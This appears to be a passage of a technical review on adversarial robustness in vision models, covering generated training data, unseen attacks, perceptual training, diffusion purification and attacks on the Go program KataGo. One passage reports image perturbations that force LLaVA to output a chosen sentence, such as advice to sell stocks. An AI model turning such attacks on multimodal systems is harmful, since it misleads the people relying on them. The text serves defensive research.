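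## Can better data replace robust training?

Adversarial training requires extra computation because it attacks the network at every step. If the right images could make ordinary training robust, most of that computation would be unnecessary, and anyone could reuse the dataset. The half a million extra photographs that Carmon and colleagues used did not make ordinary training robust, but they were unremarkable and chosen only for their resemblance to CIFAR-10. Other researchers have since tried altered images, generated images, images optimised for robustness and collections hundreds of times larger.

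### Adversarial training with altered images

Data augmentation alters existing training images to add variety. The standard version for CIFAR-10 pads each image by four pixels and cuts out a random 32×32 square. Rice and colleagues found that stronger versions, such as cutout and mixup, did not improve on early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, suspected that these methods needed weight averaging to be useful. After each update, the averaged weights θ′ move slightly towards the current weights θ:

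θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates. During robust overfitting the newer weights are worse, so including them hurts the average. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most with an augmentation that prevents this decline, such as CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another.

They tested a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using AutoAttack and one further attack. With standard crops, robust accuracy was 53.66% without averaging and 54.44% with it. With CutMix, it was about 52.5% without averaging and 57.50% with it. CutMix alone lowered robust accuracy by about one point, averaging alone raised it by less than one, and the two together raised it by almost four. With averaging, CutMix also raised the robust accuracy of a much larger WideResNet-70-16 from 57.17% to 60.07%.

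Rebuffi and colleagues explain the benefit of combining CutMix with weight averaging by comparing three snapshots from a single CutMix run. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. Averaging their weights is somewhat like taking a vote. The gain was only half a point on SVHN, where a picture often contains several digits and CutMix is poorly suited to the data.

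This improvement required no new photographs, so part of the apparent shortage of data comes from not making full use of the 50,000 existing images.

### Adversarial training with generated images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, generated a million new images with DDPM, a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. They labelled the images with an ordinary classifier, then trained a robust network on a mixture of real and generated images. Robust accuracy rose from 54.44% to 60.73% for WideResNet-28-10 and from 57.14% to 63.58% for WideResNet-70-16. These gains are too large to be due to chance, since ten runs of the smaller network without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

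The larger network had reached 65.87% with additional real photographs. The generated images gave about three-quarters of that benefit, although the generator was trained only on the original training set. Even crude images helped a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew blurry pictures from it. A mixture of these pictures and 80% real images gained 0.93 points.

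The value of generated images for robust training depends on more than their realism. Images from StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID than those from DDPM (2.57 compared with 3.15), but training with them gave a lower robust accuracy (58.17% compared with 60.73%). Gowal and colleagues found signs that StyleGAN2 had partly memorised the training set. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues would not account for such a difference, because it measures image quality by FID.

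Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, ran the best-controlled comparison. They used a newer generator, EDM, and varied the number of generated images while holding fixed the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, the TRADES loss and the number of updates. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point in training and at the end.

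| Generated images | Best | End of training | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | none |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | none |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

Robust overfitting shrinks steadily as images are added and is gone by half a million. Adding a million images raises robust accuracy by nine points if the networks with and without them are compared at their best, and by eighteen if they are compared at the end of training. A comparison without early stopping therefore doubles the apparent benefit. Clean accuracy at the best point also rises, from 84.55% to 91.13%. On CIFAR-10, as on SVHN, a shortage of images limits adversarial training.

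Longer training helps when the model does not overfit. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling training to 800 epochs brought no improvement. CutMix also stopped helping once generated images were added, and with a million of them it gave 62.81%, slightly less than the 63.35% from standard augmentation. CutMix and generated images probably reduce the same overfitting, so their gains are not additive.

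Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the photographs used to train the generator matter too. A network trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone had 21.56% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained on Tiny-ImageNet raised it to 23.40%, while adding a million from a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The second generator was trained on many more real photographs, though Wang and colleagues also used a larger share of its images in training. On ImageNet itself, which has over a million photographs, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points from generated images.

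Robust training can work without using the original photographs directly. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10 with a network trained only on generated images. But they still attacked the network throughout training, as in every other experiment in this section so far.

### Ordinary training on optimised images

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to move the attack out of training and into the construction of the dataset. They kept the min-max objective but replaced the network's weights with the training set D as the thing to optimise:

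min over D of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x + δ; D), y) ]

Here f(·; D) is the classifier that results from ordinary training on D. Retraining a network after every small change to D would take far too long, so they used kernel regression, which gives the trained classifier in a single formula:

f(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y

X holds the training images, Y their labels, and K measures how similar two images are. The classifier predicts a new image's label from the labels of the training images, giving more influence to similar ones. For a particular choice of K, the neural tangent kernel, the formula describes the outcome of training an infinitely wide network. Their method, adv-KIP, works as follows:

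1. The program takes a set of training images, 40,000 in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments.
2. It draws a second batch of images and attacks the kernel classifier on them with PGD.
3. It changes the pixels and labels of the training images so that the classifier's loss on the attacked batch goes down.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with fresh batches until robust accuracy on held-out images stops rising.

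The optimised images look much like the originals. A small convolutional network trained on them in the ordinary way had 67.03% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 31.49% after adversarial training on the original images. Under AutoAttack, the network trained on optimised images had 0.00% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 26.18%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, training on optimised images gave about 97% accuracy under PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack, where an adversarially trained network had 88.77%. Two larger CIFAR-10 networks trained on optimised images also dropped from around 50% under PGD to below 1% under AutoAttack, and a ResNet-20 failed even under PGD.

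Training on the optimised images had made the networks so confident that the gradients used by PGD almost vanished around correctly classified images. In the small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had already reached zero. The training images alone were enough to hide the gradients, whereas thermometer encoding hid them through an added step. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same fault in networks trained on a version of Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset. These networks had an accuracy of at most 0.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

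The gain from adv-KIP therefore disappears under stronger attacks. Some other dataset might still make ordinary training robust, because this search used PGD as its attacker and so favored any dataset that defeated PGD, including by hiding gradients. A search against a gradient-free attack might avoid this, but would take much more computation. However, adversarial training also relies on PGD and usually yields real robustness. Tsilivis and colleagues leave open why the two methods differ.

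### Ordinary training on 400 million images

Ordinary training might produce robust models if the dataset is large enough. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images, 8,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. The model turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify an image, a program compares its embedding with those of phrases that name the possible classes.

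*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann et al., 2024) used two of the attacks in AutoAttack, with full knowledge of the model's weights, to test a large CLIP model. The model classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly without having trained on CIFAR-10, but it failed completely under perturbations of 4/255 and even 2/255, a quarter of the size usually allowed on CIFAR-10. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports 0.00% accuracy for CLIP on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255. PGD is a fairly weak test, but a stronger attack could not lower the accuracy further. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds, for a broader range of attacks, that among CLIP models of the same design, careful selection of training images matters more than their number.

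A little adversarial training changes the result. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder, the part that computes picture embeddings, to minimise

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

FARE trains a new encoder to give an altered copy of an image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered image. The method needs no labels, and two passes through ImageNet were enough, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

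They then put the new encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, without changing the rest of the model. On a standard set of questions, accuracy without an attack fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. Accuracy under attack rose from 2.9% to 40.7% at 2/255 and from 0.0% to 30.5% at 4/255. In another test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none did with the new one, even with 10,000 attack steps.

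The gain must come from the attack in the training objective, not from the extra ImageNet photographs. If the attacker cannot change the photographs, z equals x and the original encoder already has a loss of zero, so fine-tuning on them would change nothing.

The protection does not carry over fully to other images. According to *Diversifying Counterattacks*, CLIP models fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet at a budget of 4/255 had between 5% and 16% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the method. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that TeCoA, an earlier method that fine-tunes with class labels, generalises poorly beyond the fine-tuning dataset.

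### Data, loss and model size in 320 networks

The studies so far changed one or two things at a time. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 robust networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, activation function, loss, number of attack steps, length of training and whether a million generated images were available. They fitted a model to predict a network's accuracy under AutoAttack from these choices. The most important predictors were generated data, the loss and the number of parameters.

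Accuracy varied widely with the loss and with weight averaging when training used no generated images. Once generated images were added, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that generated images remove robust overfitting, since early stopping, weight averaging and some refinements to the loss largely work by limiting it.

Debenedetti and colleagues also fitted the best accuracy for a given amount of computation:

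accuracy = C · (computation)^0.01

By this formula, using ten times the computation raises robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%. The fit is specific to their grid, which never had more than a million generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues later got much better results by increasing the number of images along with the computation.

The study behind this ranking does not compare robust training with ordinary training, because "loss" here means a choice between plain adversarial training and TRADES. The networks with weight averaging also trained four times as long as those without, so the effect of averaging cannot be separated from that of longer training. When Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the recipe that gave Gowal and colleagues 63.58%, they got 59.92% and could not find the reason. A difference of three or four points between separate papers may therefore come from details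 of the implementation, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

### Which comparisons are sound

The table lists the closest comparisons. All concern CIFAR-10 at 8/255 except the last, which concerns questions about pictures at 4/255.

| Remedy | Held fixed | Gain in robust accuracy | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix instead of standard crops | Adversarial training, weight averaging, WideResNet-28-10 | 3.1 points (54.44% to 57.50%) | AutoAttack and one further attack |
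| One million DDPM images | Adversarial training, WideResNet-28-10 | 6.3 points (54.44% to 60.73%) | AutoAttack and one further attack |
| One million EDM images | Adversarial training, WideResNet-28-10, number of updates | 9.0 points (54.37% to 63.35%) | AutoAttack |
| Optimised images | Ordinary training, small convolutional network | None (0.00%) | AutoAttack |
| Adversarial training instead of optimised images | Small convolutional network | 26.2 points (0.00% to 26.18%) | AutoAttack |
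| Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP | The rest of LLaVA | 30.5 points (0.0% to 30.5%) | Series of improved PGD attacks |

In these experiments, better data improved adversarial training but did not replace it. The record figures are weaker evidence of how much data helps, because other training settings changed too. Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with 100 million images, but they also trained five times as long as they did for their 63.58% result. Wang and colleagues' best network, at 70.69%, used more images, larger batches and longer training than their 65.54% network of the same design.

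The results for CLIP do not isolate the effect of the amount of data either, because CLIP also differs from a CIFAR-10 classifier in its architecture, use of captions and training objective. Robustness can also improve while accuracy under attack stays at 0%. If the smallest change that fools a network grew from 0.2/255 to 1.5/255 on every image, accuracy at 2/255 would still be zero.

A direct test would be to train one architecture from scratch on 4, 40 and 400 million web images, with and without adversarial training, for the same number of updates. Researchers would then measure the smallest image change that fools each network, using attacks adapted to that network. If that change grew steadily with the amount of data under ordinary training, they could estimate how many images ordinary training would need to match adversarial training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) builds adversarial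 training into CLIP's pre-training, so some of the adversarial runs are already feasible. A smaller version of the test would need little computation, because Wang and colleagues' generated images are public and ordinary training on them takes roughly a tenth of the computation of the adversarial runs.

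## Which remedies hold against attacks they were not tuned against?

Nearly all the robust accuracies so far come from attacks that make the same kind of change, within the same budget, as the attacks the networks trained on. Real attackers are under no obligation to do this. An attack can be new to a defence in four ways:

- The attacker searches harder within the same budget.
- The attacker has a larger budget for the same kind of change, such as 12/255 instead of 8/255.
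- The attacker makes another kind of change, such as bending the picture or adding fog.
- The pictures come from another source, for example sketches instead of photographs.

Adversarial training has held up well against stronger attacks such as AutoAttack. It does less well when the perturbation budget, the type of perturbation or the images differ from those used in training.

### Larger budgets

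Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.47% against changes of up to that size and 28.09% against changes of up to 12/255. A network trained against ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 dropped from 66.65% to 34.72% when they doubled the budget. The protection therefore weakens beyond the training budget but does not immediately disappear. Some of the additional errors may not be real, because even at 8/255 some attacked images no longer fit their labels.

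The obvious answer is to train with a larger budget from the start. This can make the network weaker against other kinds of change.

### Snow, fog and warped pictures

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adversarially trained 48 networks and tested them with eight attacks, mainly on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Three were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, the last of which limits the sum of all the changes. An elastic attack warps the picture by shifting its pixels, and a JPEG attack alters the frequency values in a compressed image file. The other three add fog, snow or Gabor noise, a textured pattern.

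All eight attacks search for the worst case. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes to mislead the network. Light snow chosen in this way exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

Because an attack can look weak or strong depending on its size, Kang and colleagues tested each one at six sizes and calculated

score = 100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies from training against that attack)

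A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained against that same attack. The right-hand column averages the scores for the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
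| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

(The ℓ2 budget is in brightness steps. Spread evenly over a picture of 224×224 pixels, 2,400 comes to about six steps per value.)

Training against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 triples the average score on attacks not used in training. This is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that adversarial training is only a patch. But above 8/255, robustness to the training attack keeps improving while robustness to the others falls, which resembles overfitting. Tests that use only ℓ∞ attacks would show improvement up to 16/255 and miss this decline. At 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet, both kinds of robustness still rise.

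Training against ℓ2 attacks worked best. It substantially raised the score for every unseen attack except fog, even for warping and snow, which have little in common with an ℓ2 change. But the average score was about 50, which means these networks were only about half as accurate as networks trained against each attack.

### Training against several kinds of change at once

Kang and colleagues also trained networks against two attacks at once, using whichever did more harm on each image. Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ2 took twice the computation and raised the best average score from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ1 did worse than training against ℓ1 alone.

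In a linear classifier, protection against one kind of change can interfere with protection against another. An ℓ∞ attacker reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ1 attacker does best by putting the whole allowed change into the input with the largest absolute weight, which reduces the margin by ε times that absolute weight. Suppose one strong input adds 1 to the margin per unit of weight, and each of 100 weak inputs adds 0.05. The ℓ∞ attacker may change every input by up to 0.1, and the ℓ1 attacker may make changes totaling up to 1.5.

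| Weight on the strong input | Weight on each weak input | Margin | After the ℓ∞ attack | After the ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.00 | −5.00 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A model that relies on the strong input withstands ℓ∞ changes but fails under ℓ1 changes, and the reverse is true of a model that spreads its weight over the weak inputs. A compromise between the two barely withstands both attacks.

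Deep networks show a similar trade-off. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 against four kinds of attack: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, slight warping and colour shifts. They tried three methods, following earlier work by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh among others. The best method, training on the most harmful of the four attacks for each image, produced a network that classified 21.4% of test images correctly under all four. But its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone was 25.7%, compared with 49.0% for a network trained only against them. Picking one of the four attacks at random at each step takes much less computation, but the resulting network classified only 0.7% of images correctly under all four.

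### Training against a perceptual distance

Listing kinds of change one by one will always leave some out. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried to describe the whole set of changes that people do not notice. They used LPIPS, a measure that runs two images through a neural network and compares the activations inside it:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) contains the rescaled activations from all the layers for image x. Perceptual adversarial training keeps the usual min-max objective but lets the attacker make any change that keeps the distance d below a fixed limit. The network that measures this distance can be the one being trained or a separate one, such as AlexNet.

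Laidlaw and colleagues checked the measure by showing people about 2,800 pairs of images, one image after the other for one second each, and asking whether the two were the same. The average AlexNet distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. This is good support for the measure, though people may miss changes this way that they would notice side by side.

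The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. LPA is a slow and thorough attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed for the perceptual distance.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, size 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
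| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of all four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet distance | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training did at least as well against all four attacks as training on them directly, and took about a quarter of the time. With the AlexNet distance, it resisted warping better than training against warping did. But its accuracy was lower on clean images, and about 20 points lower under ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet-100, the better version of perceptual training classified 32.5% of images correctly under five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training.

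Dai and colleagues doubt that these attacks were really new to the network, because the perceptual set already contains much of the other sets. In a test on ImageNet-100, nearly every image vulnerable to an ℓ2 or warping attack was also vulnerable to LPA. The network was trained on a larger set of changes and then tested on smaller ones, which is a weaker test than it sounds. The result is still useful, because a defender who can specify a large enough set does not need to foresee each attack inside it.

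Perceptual training has a more serious weakness against LPA. The AlexNet version was trained with a perceptual limit of 1, yet it classified only 9.8% of images correctly when LPA used a limit of 0.5. This is probably because training used a quicker version of LPA that searches less thoroughly for a damaging change. Perceptual training therefore works well against several other kinds of change but, unlike ordinary adversarial training, does not hold up against a more thorough search for the kind it was trained on.

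### A bound for unseen attacks

Dai and colleagues asked when robustness to a set of changes S should carry over to a larger set T that the trainer does not know. Their answer depends on the variation, which measures how far an attacker can move the network's scores h:

V(T) = E[ max over x′, x″ ∈ T(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

T(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the new attacker can make. Suppose the loss changes by at most ρ for each unit of change in the scores. Then

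worst-case loss under T − worst-case loss under S ≤ ρ · V(T)

This holds because T contains S, which puts the worst pictures in S and T both in T(x). Their scores therefore differ by at most the variation, and their losses by at most ρ times the variation.

The trainer cannot measure V(T), but may be able to limit it by limiting V(S). If the scores are a linear function of the pixels and T has twice the budget of S, then V(T) = 2V(S). Dai and colleagues prove a more general linear limit for a class of linear models. They do not know whether one exists for neural networks, although V(T) stayed below a linear function of V(S) for 315 saved ResNet-18 networks. In ordinary training, S contains only the original picture, so V(S) is zero for every network and provides no information about V(T), however much data the network trains on.

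This suggests adding λ · V(S) to the adversarial training loss, which penalises networks whose scores move a lot. The results below are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An image counted as correct under a new attack only if the network also classified it correctly under the original one.

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.83% | 72.91% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.47% | 48.84% |
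| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| ℓ2, size 1 | 24.94% | 24.38% |
| Warping | 4.38% | 18.62% |
| All attacks, including recolouring | 2.48% | 12.59% |

The penalty helped against the larger budget and against warping, but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The comparison does not show whether adversarial training with a larger budget, tuned to the same clean accuracy, would do as well.

Dai and colleagues then added the penalty to perceptual training with the AlexNet distance. Accuracy rose from 9.8% to 30.8% under LPA and from 26.6% to 56.9% under a second perceptual attack, and clean accuracy did not fall. These gains need checking, because accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 hardly moved, from 28.7% to 29.4%. If most ℓ∞ changes of that size lie inside the perceptual set, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, the second perceptual attack, which can use the whole set, should not leave nearly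 twice as many images correct as AutoAttack does. The perceptual attacks may have become worse at finding errors in these networks. An attack adapted to the penalty could settle whether they have.

### Purifying the input with a diffusion model

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and cleans the picture first. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model for this. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

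1. The program adds random noise to the incoming picture, enough to drown a small adversarial change but not the main shapes.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in steps, as it would when generating a picture.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model is trained against any attack, so in principle every attack is equally new. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported 88.2% clean accuracy, 70.0% under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, 70.9% under ℓ2 attacks of size 1 and 55.0% under warping. The best earlier defences against unseen attacks scored 30, 36 and 5.4 points lower on these three attacks.

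The method still needed some tuning. The best amount of noise depended on the attack, with the least for ℓ∞ and the most for warping, and Nie and colleagues used different amounts in different experiments. A defender who doesn't know the attack has to guess how much noise to use. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't handle colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour, and that it is too slow for real-time use.

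The bigger concern is that the attacks may have been too weak. DiffPure's outputs vary randomly, which makes standard attacks unreliable, so Nie and colleagues computed gradients through the whole cleaning process and averaged them over 20 random draws. Because each attack took so much computation, they used only 512 test images. The results also depended heavily on the choice of attack. On a WideResNet-28-10 with the same amount of noise, accuracy was 81.40% under an attack that other researchers had used on purification defences, but 70.64% under AutoAttack.

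Nie and colleagues also replaced the random cleaning process with a deterministic one. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They think that randomness gives real protection, but it could equally have made the gradients too noisy for the attack to follow, as in several of the defences that failed in 2018. The 70% figures, which the method's own developers reported in 2022, are therefore best read as upper bounds and are weak grounds for ranking purification above adversarial training.

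### Better data and better features without robust training

Kang and colleagues also tested networks that had never trained against an attack. The table uses the same scores as before, where 100 means a network does as well as one trained against the attack itself.

| Network and training | ℓ∞ score | Fog score | Snow score | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 2.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
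| The same, plus about a billion images | 3.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| The same, with altered textures | 2.9 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| The same, with AugMix | 6.1 | 28.6 | 24.7 | 23.2 |

A billion extra images improved the scores for fog and snow, which photographs often contain, but did almost nothing against ℓ∞ attacks. Geirhos's remedy of altering the textures of the training images raised scores by 1.4 points on average, which is direct evidence that relying less on texture gives little protection against deliberate attacks. AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each training image, did best of these and did not reduce clean accuracy, but its score of 23.2 is less than half that of ℓ2 adversarial training.

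A larger comparison gives data more credit, but with much easier attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers shifted colours and brightness at random, laid patterns of circles or polygons over the pictures, moved objects onto new backgrounds, added noise and blur, and used paintings and sketches of the same objects. They measured the success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, it followed

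success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

The success rate was 3.2 points lower with ten times as much data and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times as large. But the larger models usually also had more data. When the researchers fitted both factors together, ten times the data accounted for a reduction of only 0.46 points, and ten times the model size for 12.5. On this estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images accounts for a reduction of about two points.

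The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. They succeeded slightly more often against two models trained on about 155 times as much data. For the same number of images, attack success rates were nearly seven percentage points higher for models trained on images gathered from the web than for the rest. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of selection, because DINOv2 also differs in its training method.

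Filtering training data can also leave gaps in a model's robustness. A CLIP model trained on two billion filtered images coped better with altered colours than one of the same design trained on 400 million images from another source. But it did worse under the heaviest circle pattern, which fooled it on 87.7% of images, compared with 83.0% for the other model. The researchers suspect that the filter had removed photographs of partly hidden objects.

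These attacks apply a fixed pattern or a random change without using the model's response, so their success rate measures typical damage, not the worst case. Deliberate changes of 2/255 had completely defeated a large CLIP model, but these attacks had an average success rate of 27.9% against the contrastively trained models in this comparison, most of which were versions of CLIP. The study does not establish whether its trends would hold for attacks that follow the gradient.

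### New shapes, new colours and new pictures

An experiment in the same study shows how narrow the benefit of training on altered images can be. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet after laying a faint pattern of coloured polygons over half of the images. They then changed one property of the pattern at a time. Patterns of five-sided and twenty-sided shapes fooled the original network on 38.7% and 46.8% of images, but fooled every fine-tuned network on less than 16%. Protection also carried over to stronger and rotated patterns.

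A network trained with one colour scheme did noticeably worse on others, and training with two schemes only partly solved the problem. The network trained on the most varied patterns did best when both the shapes and the colours were new. In this case the network evidently learned to ignore a family of shapes in familiar colours, and the size of that family depended on how varied the training patterns were.

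The evidence is weaker for new pictures. More training data helped most with paintings and sketches, but huge web collections probably contain many of these, so they may not have been new to the models. Laidlaw and colleagues found that perceptual training handled random noise, blur and similar corruptions better than other adversarial training did, but these tests didn't involve an attacker either.

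With an attacker, the best evidence is still the adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models, which kept only a little robustness on pictures from another collection.

### Remedies by kind of novelty

Two of the four views, overfitting and spurious features, lack a proper test against attacks their remedies were not tuned for. None of these studies compares networks with and without early stopping, weight averaging or soft labels on another kind of change. The penalty on variation comes closest, but it was designed for unseen attacks, not to reduce overfitting. Among the remedies for spurious features, only altered textures have a result, while group DRO and last-layer retraining remain untested. Testing them would take little work, since the attacks of Kang and colleagues are public and the trained networks already exist.

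A dash in the table marks a combination that none of the studies discussed so far tested.

| Remedy | Harder search, same budget | Larger budget | Another kind of change | Another source of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one kind of change | Holds | Fades (47% to 28% from 8/255 to 12/255) | Partial; almost none against warping | Partial |
| Adversarial training, several kinds | – | – | Weak outside the kinds trained on (1.1% under LPA) | – |
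| Perceptual adversarial training | Fails under LPA (9.8%) | – | Best of the trained defences, at a cost in clean accuracy | Better on noise and blur, without an attacker |
| Penalty on variation | Holds under AutoAttack; doubtful under perceptual attacks | Some gain (28% to 34%) | Some gain, at a cost in clean accuracy | – |
| Diffusion purification | Doubtful | – | 55% to 71% reported in 2022; weak on colours | – |
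| More or better data, ordinary training | Fails | Fails | Small gains, mainly on fog and snow | Gains, without an attacker |
| More data, adversarial training | Holds | – | – | – |
| Early stopping and weight averaging | Holds, with adversarial training | – | – | – |
| Less reliance on texture | Almost no gain | – | Very small gain | Gains on some corruptions, without an attacker |
| Group DRO, last-layer retraining | – | – | – | Gains for rare groups, without an attacker |

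## The same remedies in Go programs and language models

The rules of Go determine who has won, whereas in image studies it can be unclear whether an altered picture should keep its original label. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones from the board by filling every empty point next to it.

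Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons to expect robustness in Go, if anywhere. The best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them. There is also no basic conflict between clean and robust accuracy, since perfect play works against every opponent.

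### The cyclic attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search follows the suggested moves and uses the network to assess the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

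*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. The program won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The attacking program is so weak at Go that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by leading it to build a ring of connected stones, known as a cyclic group, and then surrounding and capturing the ring, whose safety KataGo evaluates incorrectly. More search didn't solve the problem, because the attack still won games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

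### Three defences against newly trained attackers

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games against itself has started from hand-written positions with cyclic groups. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning altogether.

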